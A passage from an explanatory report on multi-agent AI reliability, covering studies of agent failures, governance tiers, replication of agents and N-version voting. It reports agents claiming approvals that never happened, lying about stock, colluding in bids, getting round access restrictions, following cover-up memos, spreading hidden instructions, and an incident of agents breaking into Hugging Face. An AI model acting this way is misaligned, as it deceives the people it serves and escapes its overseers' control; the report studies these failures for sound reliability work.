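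Corrupted instructions did the most damage. With contradictory or vague instructions, MetaGPT scored at most 13.7% and Table-Critic between 17% and 41%. Some agents noticed the contradiction but had no way to ask the user what was meant. Under blind trust, MetaGPT and Camel failed every task they had previously solved.

To test blind trust in Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told its judge to accept every answer without checking. The system scored 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 obeyed, so the revisions never started, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and caught the errors. A model that is better at following instructions will also follow bad ones more faithfully, which matters in an open market, where text written by strangers can contain instructions.

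These numbers do not isolate the effect of architecture, because each system worked on a different kind of task. Some of the gap between MetaGPT and Table-Critic may come from the difference between programming and reading tables. Fault injection can also test only faults that somebody has already thought of, and it requires access to the agents' instructions and messages. The hospital could therefore run such tests on its own agents but not on a supplier's.

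### A²-Failures: agents that serve different principals

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, a situation that MAST leaves out. They recorded more than 2,500 runs and derived from them a taxonomy called A²-Failures (agent-to-agent failures).

Each agent ran in its own sealed container, with its own documents, tools, passwords and network access, and a private brief from its principal. The agents could reach each other only through a message hub, which let them list the other agents and what each offered, send messages and wait for replies. The lead agent could also submit the result through the hub. The agents ran inside the commercial products Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, on much newer models than MAST's, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

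The 488 scenarios were built so that no agent could finish alone. In 374, the principals' interests agreed, as when a lead lawyer's agent needed documents that specialists held. Another 56 mixed shared and conflicting interests. In one group of these, an agent had instructions in a private memo to cover up the cause of a security incident, and a colleague held the evidence. The remaining 58 were competitive and included car sales, auctions and contract negotiations.

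Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run on three layers. The environment layer records what each agent did, such as which files it opened. The outcome layer checks the finished product, and the conduct layer examines how each agent behaved in its messages. Outcome checks alone can miss problems in conduct. In one run, a client's agent and a vendor's agent settled a dispute over a broken service agreement. They agreed on $24,000 in credits and filed matching records that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed a confidential finding about the cause of an outage in order to argue against paying more.

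They also had to decide what counts as a failure when the parties want different things. They judge each agent against its own principal's legitimate interests and the rules of the setting, so keeping a secret can be loyal when a negotiator does it but a failure when a compliance officer does.

The taxonomy began with software that tagged visible events, such as a submission made while a question was still unanswered. Open coding followed until the categories settled, and the important tags were then compared with the environment records. This comparison matters most when an agent says "I have no access" or "the document was not provided", since only the record can show whether that is true.

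### Twenty modes in four categories

Five of the modes concern finding and using other agents. A lead agent may contact nobody, even though the directory lists an agent with the material it needs. It may contact others only if the task description includes what they hold. An agent may also wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. In one task that needed a web search, the only agent with internet access tried its built-in tool twice, was refused both times, and told another agent that it had no usable access. In another run, an agent with the same access sent a request from the command line and found the answer. Finally, an agent may fail to use an answer it receives, or may change or drop a condition, such as a price limit, when passing work on.

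Five more concern the parties' records and their picture of what the other side holds:

- An agent asks a counterpart to analyse material that only the asker has.
- It submits the result before a reply has come. This happened more often in larger teams, where more questions were open at once.
- It declares a document missing without asking the listed agent that holds it. One lead agent reported that an expert's report in an antitrust case was "not provided", although a specialist it had never contacted had the report.
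- Two parties file records that disagree where the rules require them to match.
- A record cannot be traced back to the person who authorised the action.

Four modes concern verification. An agent may never re-check a claim, or may treat someone's account of the evidence as the evidence itself. It may have all the facts that reveal a contradiction but not connect them, or it may notice the contradiction and do nothing useful about it. In one scenario that shows the fourth mode, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent said that only two were left and that more would take 18 days. The warehouse in fact held 40. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping board showed cartons of the same tent about to leave the warehouse, but when the merchant's agent repeated its story, the shopper's agent gave up and bought nothing.

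The last six concern conduct. Agents claimed actions or approvals that never happened, revealed private information, followed a private instruction despite contrary evidence, colluded, looked for ways around restrictions, and acted on authority that had expired or not yet begun. One agent with no web access got its answer by calling its model provider's service, which could search the web. Collusion depended on the model and on prompting, and no model colluded unless encouraged to coordinate. When a car market's instructions encouraged buyers to do so, buyers in Codex and Cursor agreed on which of them would make the purchase. Buyers running on Claude refused in one run, and one of them called the proposal bid rigging.

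Shekkizhar and colleagues compared the 20 failure modes with MAST. Seven have no counterpart in MAST, including collusion and records that disagree across organisations. Five appear in MAST in much the same form, including submitting too early and ignoring another agent's answer. These five still occur in models newer than the ones Cemri and colleagues studied.

### No agent went back to the source

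No agent in any of the runs re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to check a peer's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system of such agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the procedure forces a check.

The agents did sometimes check claims. They repeated some calculations, and they noticed when a claim conflicted with records they already had, as the shopper's agent did. They could not open files inside another party's container, and Shekkizhar and colleagues do not count the runs in which an independent check was possible. It was clearly possible in some runs. In one task where every agent had web access, the coordinator accepted text that other agents said they had copied from news sites, and praised the agreement among "four distinct outlets", without opening any of the pages. The quotations were genuine, but the coordinator could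 not have known that without checking.

Agents did verify when the rules of the task required it. In one scenario, a release agent had to test a trained model before approving it. The model failed, the other party rebuilt it, and the release agent approved it only after later tests showed no difference from the expected output. In sealed-bid auctions, deceptive buyers lost to honest ones because the rules awarded the item to the highest authorised bid, regardless of what anyone had said beforehand.

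For the gown market, this suggests that the hospital should not rely on its agent to decide to look up a supplier's sterilisation certificate. The purchasing procedure could instead withhold payment until the agent has retrieved the certificate from the issuing body.

Analysis agents did much of the study's tagging. People verified the most important tags, but Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other failures. They report no agreement score, whereas MAST does. Each model ran only in a product suited to it, so a difference between Claude and GPT-5.6 might come from the difference between Claude Code and Codex. They therefore make claims about which failures occur, not how often. They also prompted some of the misconduct with cover-up memos and encouragement to collude, which shows what agents will do under such instructions but not how common the instructions are.

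The runs were not fully open either, because one research team operated the hub, knew every agent's identity and could read every log. The hospital has none of these advantages when it deals with a supplier's agent.

### Three tiers of governance

The three governance tiers of Reid and colleagues show how far such an experiment is from the open internet.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, as members of a marketplace do, and each controls only its own agents. In **open environments**, there is no central authority. Participants may adopt common standards voluntarily, but agents have to distrust strangers by default. A² scenarios with separate principals and a common hub resemble the federated tier.

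An organisation can change tier without noticing. If the hospital builds a chat service for human suppliers and one supplier sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the hospital does not govern. Risks also accumulate from tier to tier. Agents under a single owner already misunderstand each other, pass errors along and talk themselves into false consensus (agreement on a wrong answer). Federated systems keep these problems and add others caused by separate ownership. A selection of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe shows that the evidence for them varies a great deal.

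| Failure | Tier | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents treat an invented fact as real | Singular | In the AI Village in 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, another created an empty file with that name, and four agents searched for the list for four days | Observed |
| Hidden instructions spread from agent to agent | Federated | Researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook | Attempts observed; spread through several organisations forecast |
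| An outsider draws an agent onto channels that its owner does not govern | Federated | Zenity Labs, a security firm, made an agent accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram | Demonstrated in a security test |
| Pricing agents settle on high prices without an agreement | Federated | Margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three German petrol stations competed using pricing software | Observed with older software; simulated with language models |
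| Agents exhaust a resource they share | Federated | Language models depleted simulated fisheries and pastures | Simulated |

For open environments, Reid and colleagues add failures that appear across whole populations of agents. The deploying organisation cannot verify whom its agent is dealing with, and one party may pose as many parties (a Sybil attack). They also warn of agent populations that copy themselves, capture shared infrastructure, or acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. These dangers, which they present as large-scale versions of malfunctions that already concern AI safety researchers, are best read as forecasts.

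In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that harm to third parties is no longer hypothetical. However, all the agents belonged to one company, so this was a failure under singular governance that reached an outsider. It shows that agents can act together in ways their principal did not approve, but leaves open how agents with many different owners would behave.

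### How the new modes fit the three causes

The schemes divide failures by task stage, by where a fault enters, by which part of an interaction breaks, or by governance. None uses the older division by cause, which separates infrastructure, non-compliant agents and emergent failure. Sorting a dozen of their failure modes under those three causes shows where the older division still works.

| Mode | Described by | Closest cause | Fit |
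|---|---|---|---|
| One message arrives many times over | Jia and colleagues | Infrastructure | Good |
| The conversation history is lost | Cemri and colleagues | Infrastructure | Poor |
| An agent disobeys the task's requirements | Cemri and colleagues | Non-compliant agent | Good |
| An agent claims an approval that never happened | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Non-compliant agent | Good |
| An agent looks for a way around a restriction | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Non-compliant agent | Good |
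| An agent reveals its principal's private information | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Non-compliant agent | Poor |
| An agent has orders to trust another blindly | Jia and colleagues | Non-compliant agent | Poor |
| Agents reach a false consensus | Reid and colleagues | Emergent failure | Good |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Reid and colleagues | Emergent failure | Good |
| Agents collude | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Non-compliant agents or emergent failure | Poor |
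| Hidden instructions spread from agent to agent | Reid and colleagues | Non-compliant agent, then emergent failure | Poor |
| No agent re-checks a peer's claim | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Emergent failure | Poor |

Some failures fit these categories poorly because of how language-model agents work. The software around a model may drop old messages to save space, so an agent can lose its history even when the hosts and links are working perfectly, though the loss looks like an infrastructure fault. An agent told to trust blindly is following its instructions, so the fault lies with whoever wrote them. Hidden instructions have a malicious author, but the agents that pass them on may not be malicious and may even be following instructions unusually well.

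Other failures occur because the system has several principals. An agent that reveals its principal's lowest price harms that principal without necessarily breaking a market rule. Collusion falls into two classes, depending on how it arises. Buyers who agree in messages to rig a bid are non-compliant, whereas sellers whose agents only adapt to each other's prices can cause the same harm without any agreement.

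The missing re-check is the hardest to classify, because no rule required it and its absence does no harm as long as every claim is true. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the agent has accepted a dependence on its peer, so the peer's fault can pass through it. The missing check is therefore a weakness that lets other faults spread, whatever their cause.

Infrastructure failures take up little of the table, partly because the experiments ran on working machines. The hub that Shekkizhar and colleagues built also turned a timeout into a polite notice so that agents would not wait for each other forever. In an open market, servers do crash and there is no such hub to handle timeouts.

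## Replicating agents to survive crashes

The usual protection against a server crash is to keep a copy of the agent on another server. If the hospital's purchasing agent crashes halfway through a tender for gowns, a copy with a record of the bids received so far can finish the job, and the suppliers may never notice. The copies must have the same record of events, and keeping them consistent takes computing time. Designers have two basic ways to do this.

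### Active and passive replication

In active replication, every copy of an agent receives and processes every message. The copies start in the same state and handle messages in the same order, so their states should stay identical. When one crashes, the others continue almost without delay. The drawback is that every copy repeats the same work, so three copies need about three times the computation of one.

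In passive replication, only one copy, the primary, does the work. It periodically sends its state to idle backups, and if it crashes, one of them restarts from the last state it received. This uses less processor time than active replication, although saving the state adds overhead, and recovery takes longer. If the primary last sent its state at 10:00 and crashed at 10:04, the backup will lack the bids that arrived in between unless it can replay them from a log. *Dynamic Adaptation of Replication Strategies for Reliable Agents* (Briot, Guessoum and colleagues, 2002) recommends active replication where crashes are frequent or deadlines are strict, and passive replication elsewhere.

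Active replication also requires the agent to be deterministic, meaning that the same messages in the same order always lead to the same state. Agents that run on language models usually aren't, because the model picks each word at random from a probability distribution. Suppose a gown supplier runs two active copies of its agent, and in response to a hospital's announcement one bids €4.10 per gown and the other €4.30. The software forwards only the first bid, €4.10, but the copies now have different records of what the supplier promised. If the copy that bid €4.10 crashes, the other will invoice the hospital at €4.30. Turning off the random choice helps only partly, because small rounding differences between machines can still change a word, and two copies that search the web at different moments may read different pages.

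A safer design lets one copy make all the random choices. Marin, Bertier and Sens (2003) included this in *DARX*, a framework for replicating agents written in Java. In its semi-active strategy, a leader forwards each incoming message to followers, which also process it. If the programmer marks the agent as non-deterministic, the leader makes the unpredictable decisions and sends the resulting state changes to the followers. With a language-model agent, the followers could store the leader's answer instead of generating their own, which would also avoid running the model again.

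Passive replication has a related weakness. If the primary sends a bid after its last save and then crashes, the backup may generate a different bid when it replays the announcement. The primary can prevent this by recording each answer with its backups before sending it.

| | Active | Semi-active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes messages | Every copy | The leader and its followers | The primary |
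| Cost while nothing fails | High | High, but lower if followers only store answers | Low, plus the cost of saving state |
| Delay after a crash | Very short | Short | Longest |
| Effect of random choices | Copies drift apart | Followers adopt the leader's choice | A backup may choose differently when it repeats work |

### Replication groups in DARX

DARX puts all the copies of an agent into a replication group. Other agents address the group by a single name and do not know how many members it has. A group can mix replication strategies. For example, the hospital's purchasing agent might have a leader, a follower that sees every message, and a standby that receives the leader's state every few minutes. If the leader's server crashes, the group recovers.

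1. The servers regularly send each other messages to show that they are running. When one server's messages stop, the others suspect a crash.
2. The naming service, which keeps track of where every copy runs, removes the lost copies from its list and notifies the surviving members of each group.
3. The copy best placed to continue becomes the new leader. DARX ranks copies by a "degree of consistency", which depends mainly on how closely each one has tracked the leader and also on factors such as the load on its host. The follower would normally win over the standby.
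4. The new leader reviews the group's arrangements and may create another copy to replace the one that died.

The suspicion in step 1 can be wrong, because a slow network also delays messages. DARX assumes that a copy it has declared dead takes no further part, but in an open market, a supplier's old leader might only be slow. It and its successor could then both accept orders and promise the same gowns to two hospitals. The hospitals would see a Byzantine fault, although the supplier had only tried to protect itself against crashes.

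The leader can also change the group's strategy while the agent is running. It does so after a failure, when the agent becomes more or less important, or when the load on the machines makes the overhead of the copies too high. It can add or remove copies, or turn a follower into a standby.

Marin and colleagues tested whether this flexibility helps, using the "dining philosophers", a standard problem in which agents compete for shared chopsticks. A thinking philosopher had no backup because it held nothing the others needed. A hungry one, which had asked for chopsticks, had a passive backup, and an eating one had a semi-active follower. The table agent, which handed out the chopsticks, always had a follower. The experiment ran on eight machines, with between 2 and 50 philosophers eating 100 meals in total.

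The adaptive system took only slightly longer than one whose philosophers had no copies, and it was much faster overall than one that gave every philosopher a permanent follower. With only two philosophers, however, switching took more time than it saved. Marin and colleagues discarded every run in which something crashed, so the experiment measured how much replication slowed the system but not how much it helped after a crash. They expected the permanent followers to recover faster, since a thinking philosopher with no copy has to start from scratch.

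### Why copies should go to critical agents

Copying every agent in a large system usually takes too many resources. Designers therefore try to estimate each agent's criticality, meaning how much damage its failure would do to the whole organisation.

Suppose the operator of the gown market runs four agents. A matchmaker has a loss weight of 100, a payment agent has a weight of 10, and two agents that answer routine questions have a weight of 1 each. The operator can run eight copies in total, counting the originals. Each copy is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and an agent fails only if all its copies are lost. An agent with weight w and n copies then contributes w × 0.1ⁿ to the expected loss. The operator could give every agent two copies or favour the important ones:

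Two each: (100 + 10 + 1 + 1) × 0.1² = 1.12

Four, two, one and one: 100 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.31

Giving more of the same eight copies to the important agents cuts the expected loss by almost three quarters. No other arrangement does better, though some do equally well. For example, the matchmaker's fourth copy would be just as useful as a second copy of one of the question-answering agents. Each extra copy removes 90% of an agent's remaining expected loss, so an agent that matters ten times as much needs only about one more copy.

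The rule that DimaX uses ignores these diminishing returns. DimaX is a platform that combines DARX with software for building agents, and Faci, Guessoum and Marin (2006) described it in a paper of the same name. It gives each agent a minimum number of copies, r, and shares out R further copies in proportion to criticality:

n = round(r + w × R / W)

Here w is the agent's criticality and W is the sum over all agents. If we use the loss weights as criticalities and set r = 1 and R = 4, the matchmaker gets five copies and every other agent gets one. The expected loss is 1.20, slightly higher than if every agent had two copies. The rule works better when criticality scores are closer together. Guessoum, Briot and colleagues call it an initial formula in *Towards Reliable Multi-Agent Systems*. They point to a later method that treats placing copies as an optimisation problem and accounts for each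 copy's probability of failure.

The example also depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Hammar and Li (2026) note in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* that one failure makes others more likely, for instance when two copies run in the same region or on the same operating system. In their model, a copy that depends on k failed copies fails in the next period with probability p × (1 + k), capped at 1. If p is 0.1 and three of the matchmaker's copies have failed, the fourth fails with probability 0.4. An event that destroys all the copies at once is even worse. If all four run in a data centre that goes down with probability 0.02, the matchmaker alone adds at least 2 to the expected loss, whereas two copies in separate places would add only 1.

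### Estimating criticality

Loss weights are rarely known in advance, and they change as agents take on new work. *Experience and Prospects for Various Control Strategies for Self-Replicating Multi-Agent Systems* (Briot, Guessoum and colleagues, 2006) compared five sources of evidence for estimating these weights.

- **Program code.** Software looks for instructions that send messages and works out which agents may depend on which others.
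- **Messages.** A monitor counts the messages that agents actually exchange. A refined version gives a request more weight than a cancellation.
- **Roles.** The designer assigns a weight to each role, such as 0.7 for the agent that starts a Contract Net round and 0.4 for one that takes part. Agents can declare their roles, or a monitor can infer them from the messages. An agent that sends a call for proposals, for example, must be the initiator.
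- **Rules.** An agent's deadlines and obligations show when others are relying on it.
- **Plans.** If agents disclose what they intend to do next, the system can estimate how critical they will soon become.

Each source can be misleading. A payment agent that sends one message a day may matter more than one that sends messages constantly. In an open market, a supplier might send pointless messages to obtain extra copies at the operator's expense.

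DimaX attaches a monitor to every agent and every host. In *Adaptive Replication of Large-Scale MASs*, Guessoum measured the monitoring overhead in a system of agents that schedule meetings using the Contract Net protocol. As the system grew from 100 to 250 agents, the overhead rose by about 3% when the monitors only counted messages and by about 21% when they also weighed each message's type. The description of monitoring overhead as almost constant therefore fits simple counting better.

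To test whether copies went to the right agents, the experimenters ran 200 agents on ten machines and stopped 100 of them at random over ten minutes. A run failed if they stopped a critical agent that had no copy. Both ways of analysing messages protected more runs than assigning copies at random, and weighing message types worked best. Both methods needed at least as many extra copies as there were critical agents, so better estimates did not make up for a shortage of copies.

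It is unclear which source is best. In the 2006 comparison, also with 200 agents, declared roles were the most accurate guide. In a later test with 1,500 agents and 1,000 injected faults, Guessoum and colleagues found that dependences inferred from messages did better than roles. Both tests used meeting scheduling, where a negotiation failed if its initiator crashed without a copy. A designer who gives initiators a high weight has therefore already supplied much of the information the system needs to choose which agents to copy. Random placement is also a weak baseline, and none of these tests included the shared failures that Hammar and Li describe.

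### More copies for agents with obligations

Obligations are a promising guide to an agent's importance in open systems because an observer can see them without looking inside the agent. In *On Fault Tolerance in Law-Governed Multi-Agent Systems*, Gatti, de Carvalho and colleagues developed this idea by combining DimaX with XMLaw, a language for writing a system's rules. A mediator enforces these rules by checking every message. When an agent acquires an obligation, the mediator can notify the replication software that the agent now matters more.

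In the gown market, the hospital's agent would become more critical when the hospital accepts a delivery and owes payment, because a crash then would leave the supplier waiting for its money. Once the agent sends proof of payment, it would become less critical and the operator could use the spare copies elsewhere. Deadlines can also make an agent more critical. If a buyer has two minutes to accept an offer, the seller must hold the goods during that time, so the buyer's agent is temporarily more critical.

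Each event changes the agent's criticality by a simple product:

new criticality = old criticality ± (weight of the event type × value of the event)

The designer sets both the type weight and the value. In one example, taking on a role has a type weight of 0.2 and becoming a seller has a value of 0.7, so an agent that becomes a seller gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. An obligation to pay has a value of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a deadline to answer.

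Gatti and colleagues tried the method on a model of SELIC, the Brazilian system that settles trades in government securities. One bank sold securities to another and promised to buy them back the next day, and the buyer had to sell them back. Both faced daily fines for failing to do so. The buyer's obligations raised its agent's score so far that it ended up with more copies than the SELIC agent, although no trade could go through without SELIC. Gatti and colleagues concluded that designers would have to adjust the weights after trial runs. Designers can therefore use obligations to tell when an agent's importance changes, but they still have to judge how much an obligation matters compared with a central role. The method also relied on a single central mediator, which Gatti and colleagues recognised as an obstacle to larger systems.

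### Teams of brokers

A matchmaker is a special case because many agents rely on it at once. *The Adaptive Agent Architecture* (Kumar, Cohen and Levesque, 2000) describes how to protect such go-betweens, or brokers, by organizing them as a team. Every broker does useful work and can substitute for the others, so none needs an idle backup.

*Multimodal Systems* (2020) quotes the team's two standing commitments. If a registered agent loses its connection, the brokers intend to reconnect with it for as long as it stays registered. They also aim to keep at least N brokers in the team, where N is fixed when the team forms. Suppose three brokers serve the gown market and the one that handles the sterilisation firm crashes. The remaining two share the commitment to that firm, so one of them reconnects to it and buyers can find it again. If N is three, the team also has to bring in a new broker.

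Kumar and Cohen used experiments to support their argument that teamwork could achieve this without undue overhead. Marin and colleagues called the overhead "tremendous" and said that it grew with the system, but they gave no measurements of it. They also pointed out that the method does not recover the ordinary agents that the brokers serve. If the sterilisation firm's agent crashes, a broker can at best direct the buyer to another steriliser.

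One advantage of broker teams in open markets is that brokers run by different companies could back each other up by sharing registrations, without handing over their code. But they would have to trust each other, because a dishonest broker could keep its commitments to stay connected and still send every buyer to a favoured supplier.

### What copying cannot fix, and who can copy

Everything so far assumes, as DARX and DimaX do, that agents fail by crashing. Identical copies offer little protection when that assumption is false. Four copies of the sterilisation firm's agent would all have the same date bug, so each would schedule the gowns too late. A malformed order that crashes the leader may also crash each successor that replays it from the log. Copies that call the same language-model provider all stop when that provider has an outage. Protection against shared bugs requires versions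 that differ from one another.

Replication also does not help against a malicious owner. A fraudulent supplier's agent does what the supplier wants, so replicating it only allows the fraud to continue when one copy crashes.

Ownership is a more basic limit on replication, because making a working copy of an agent requires its code, its current state and any passwords or signing keys it uses. DARX also requires programmers to build each agent on DARX classes, and every host has to run a DARX server. The market's operator can therefore copy its matchmaker and payment agent, and the hospital can copy its purchasing agent, but neither can copy a supplier's agent without the supplier's cooperation. Gatti and colleagues' scheme has the same limit. A mediator can see that a supplier has taken on a large obligation, but in an open market only the supplier, or a platform hosting its agent, can create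 the extra copies.

Guessoum and colleagues describe AgentScape, an architecture from the Free University of Amsterdam that splits each agent into a public part that never changes and a private part that must remain unique. Anyone may copy the public part. For example, a directory could keep copies of a supplier's product catalogue and answer questions about it while the supplier's server is down. It could not make a binding bid, because the supplier's current stock and signing key would be in the private part.

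The hospital's remaining option is to duplicate the service instead of the agent, by lining up a second gown supplier whose agent has its own code, servers and owner. This also protects against some bugs and some dishonesty, but the hospital may have to pay the second supplier to keep capacity free, and both suppliers may depend on the same steriliser.

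## Voting among different versions to mask wrong answers

Identical copies of an agent share its bugs, so they cannot correct each other's wrong answers, but different versions might. In N-version programming, which Avižienis and a colleague proposed in 1978, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. Every version processes each input, and a separate program, the voter, passes on the majority answer. If the sterilisation firm ran three differently written schedulers and only one read the month before the day, the other two would outvote it and the gowns would be ready on time.

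Voting comes from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a component and use the majority result. This works because physical parts tend to wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same reasoning does not automatically apply to software, whose faults come from its design.

### The majority formula

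Suppose each of three versions is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote fails if exactly two versions are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs of wrong versions, so:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each of three versions is wrong 10% of the time, the vote fails 2.8% of the time. With five versions, the figure falls to 0.9%. These figures slightly overstate the failure rate, because two wrong versions may give different wrong answers, and a voter that receives three different answers can stop and ask for help. Voting requires versions that are right more than half the time. If each of three versions is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

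Now suppose the versions have a fault in common that makes all three wrong together in 5% of cases. To keep each version's overall error rate at 10%, let each one err independently in a share q = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3% of the remaining cases. Then:

P(vote fails) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² − 2q³) ≈ 0.058

The vote now fails 5.8% of the time, twice as often as before, although no single version has become less accurate. Five versions would reduce the failure rate only to 5.1%, and no number of versions could bring it below 5%. Engineers call this shared failure common-mode failure.

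Even weakly correlated errors can make a voting system fail far more often than predicted. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the company Lyzr reported that voting among up to 13 language-model agents reduced errors from 5% to 3.4 per million actions. They also measured a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. Their formula for correlated errors adds this correlation times the individual error rate (0.08 × 0.05), which allows for about 4,000 errors per million actions.

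### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Doubts that separately written versions fail independently go back to an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A heavily tested 28th program supplied the correct answers.

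Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the experiment required a comparison function with limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected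 that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes on those parts even when they work separately.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misdescribing what they had done. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concluded only that a system's reliability could be lower than the independence formula predicts. They stated that this did not mean N-version programming never works.

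Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. Shared failures at that level would be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

### The same experiment with coding agents

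Paying several teams to write the same program was expensive, which limited the method to a few specialised uses. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used the same specification, 200 entry tests and million further tests. The study combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests.

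The failures were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent product did not remove the overlap. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent products, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of the shared failures came from the part of the program that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a much smaller circle can contain them. A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which did not define how to measure a certain angle.

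Yet voting helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often the majority was wrong. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

The two findings are compatible because a vote removes the errors that programs make alone and keeps the ones they share. One program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures across the 48 programs. In any group of three that included it, the other two could outvote it on most of those tests. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so much of the improvement from 387 to 131 comes from protection against picking that one program.

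By contrast, voting failed to mask the shared circle fault whenever two members of a group had it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The remaining 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, and the worst had 419, which is also the number of tests on which programs failed together in each of the three languages. A group of three was thus either nearly perfect or wrong on almost all the shared inputs.

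A buyer of such software would therefore gain more from finding the circle fault than from adding a fourth or fifth version at random. The buyer might not need voting either, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every Codex program that passed the entry tests. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and ran each configuration once, so the exact numbers would change if the experiment were repeated.

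### Measuring how often versions fail together

Researchers usually describe common-mode failure by the correlation ρ between the errors of two versions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the versions always fail together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard conversion from N correlated voters to an equivalent number of independent ones:

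N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example with a 5% shared failure rate, ρ is about 0.47. Three versions are then worth about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.1.

The figure can be much worse in practice. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared share-trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three models from different makers, and found a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the models had been independent. These figures imply that one model alone was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

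However, the correlation between pairs of models does not fully determine the result of a vote. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get two of four questions wrong.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one mistake, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first case and on only one in the second. A perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if any model has one, would do better in the first case.

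*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proposes measuring how often every model is wrong on the same question. If that share is β, no method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In a test of 67 models on competition mathematics, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.1%. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 17 problems. A user can estimate β for any set of models from one batch of questions with known answers.

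### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

The missile-defence program is a single task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had with their entry test, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every remaining test.

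The average program was correct 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. To judge the size of the improvement, Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

| Which programs voted | Share of the possible gain, three voters | Share of the possible gain, five voters |
|---|---|---|
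| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model only | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| In one language only | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| From one prompt style only | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Using different models mattered most, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three voters and 69% with five.

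Programs that fail on different tests may still have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. With slightly different tests, their failure patterns might have looked far more alike.

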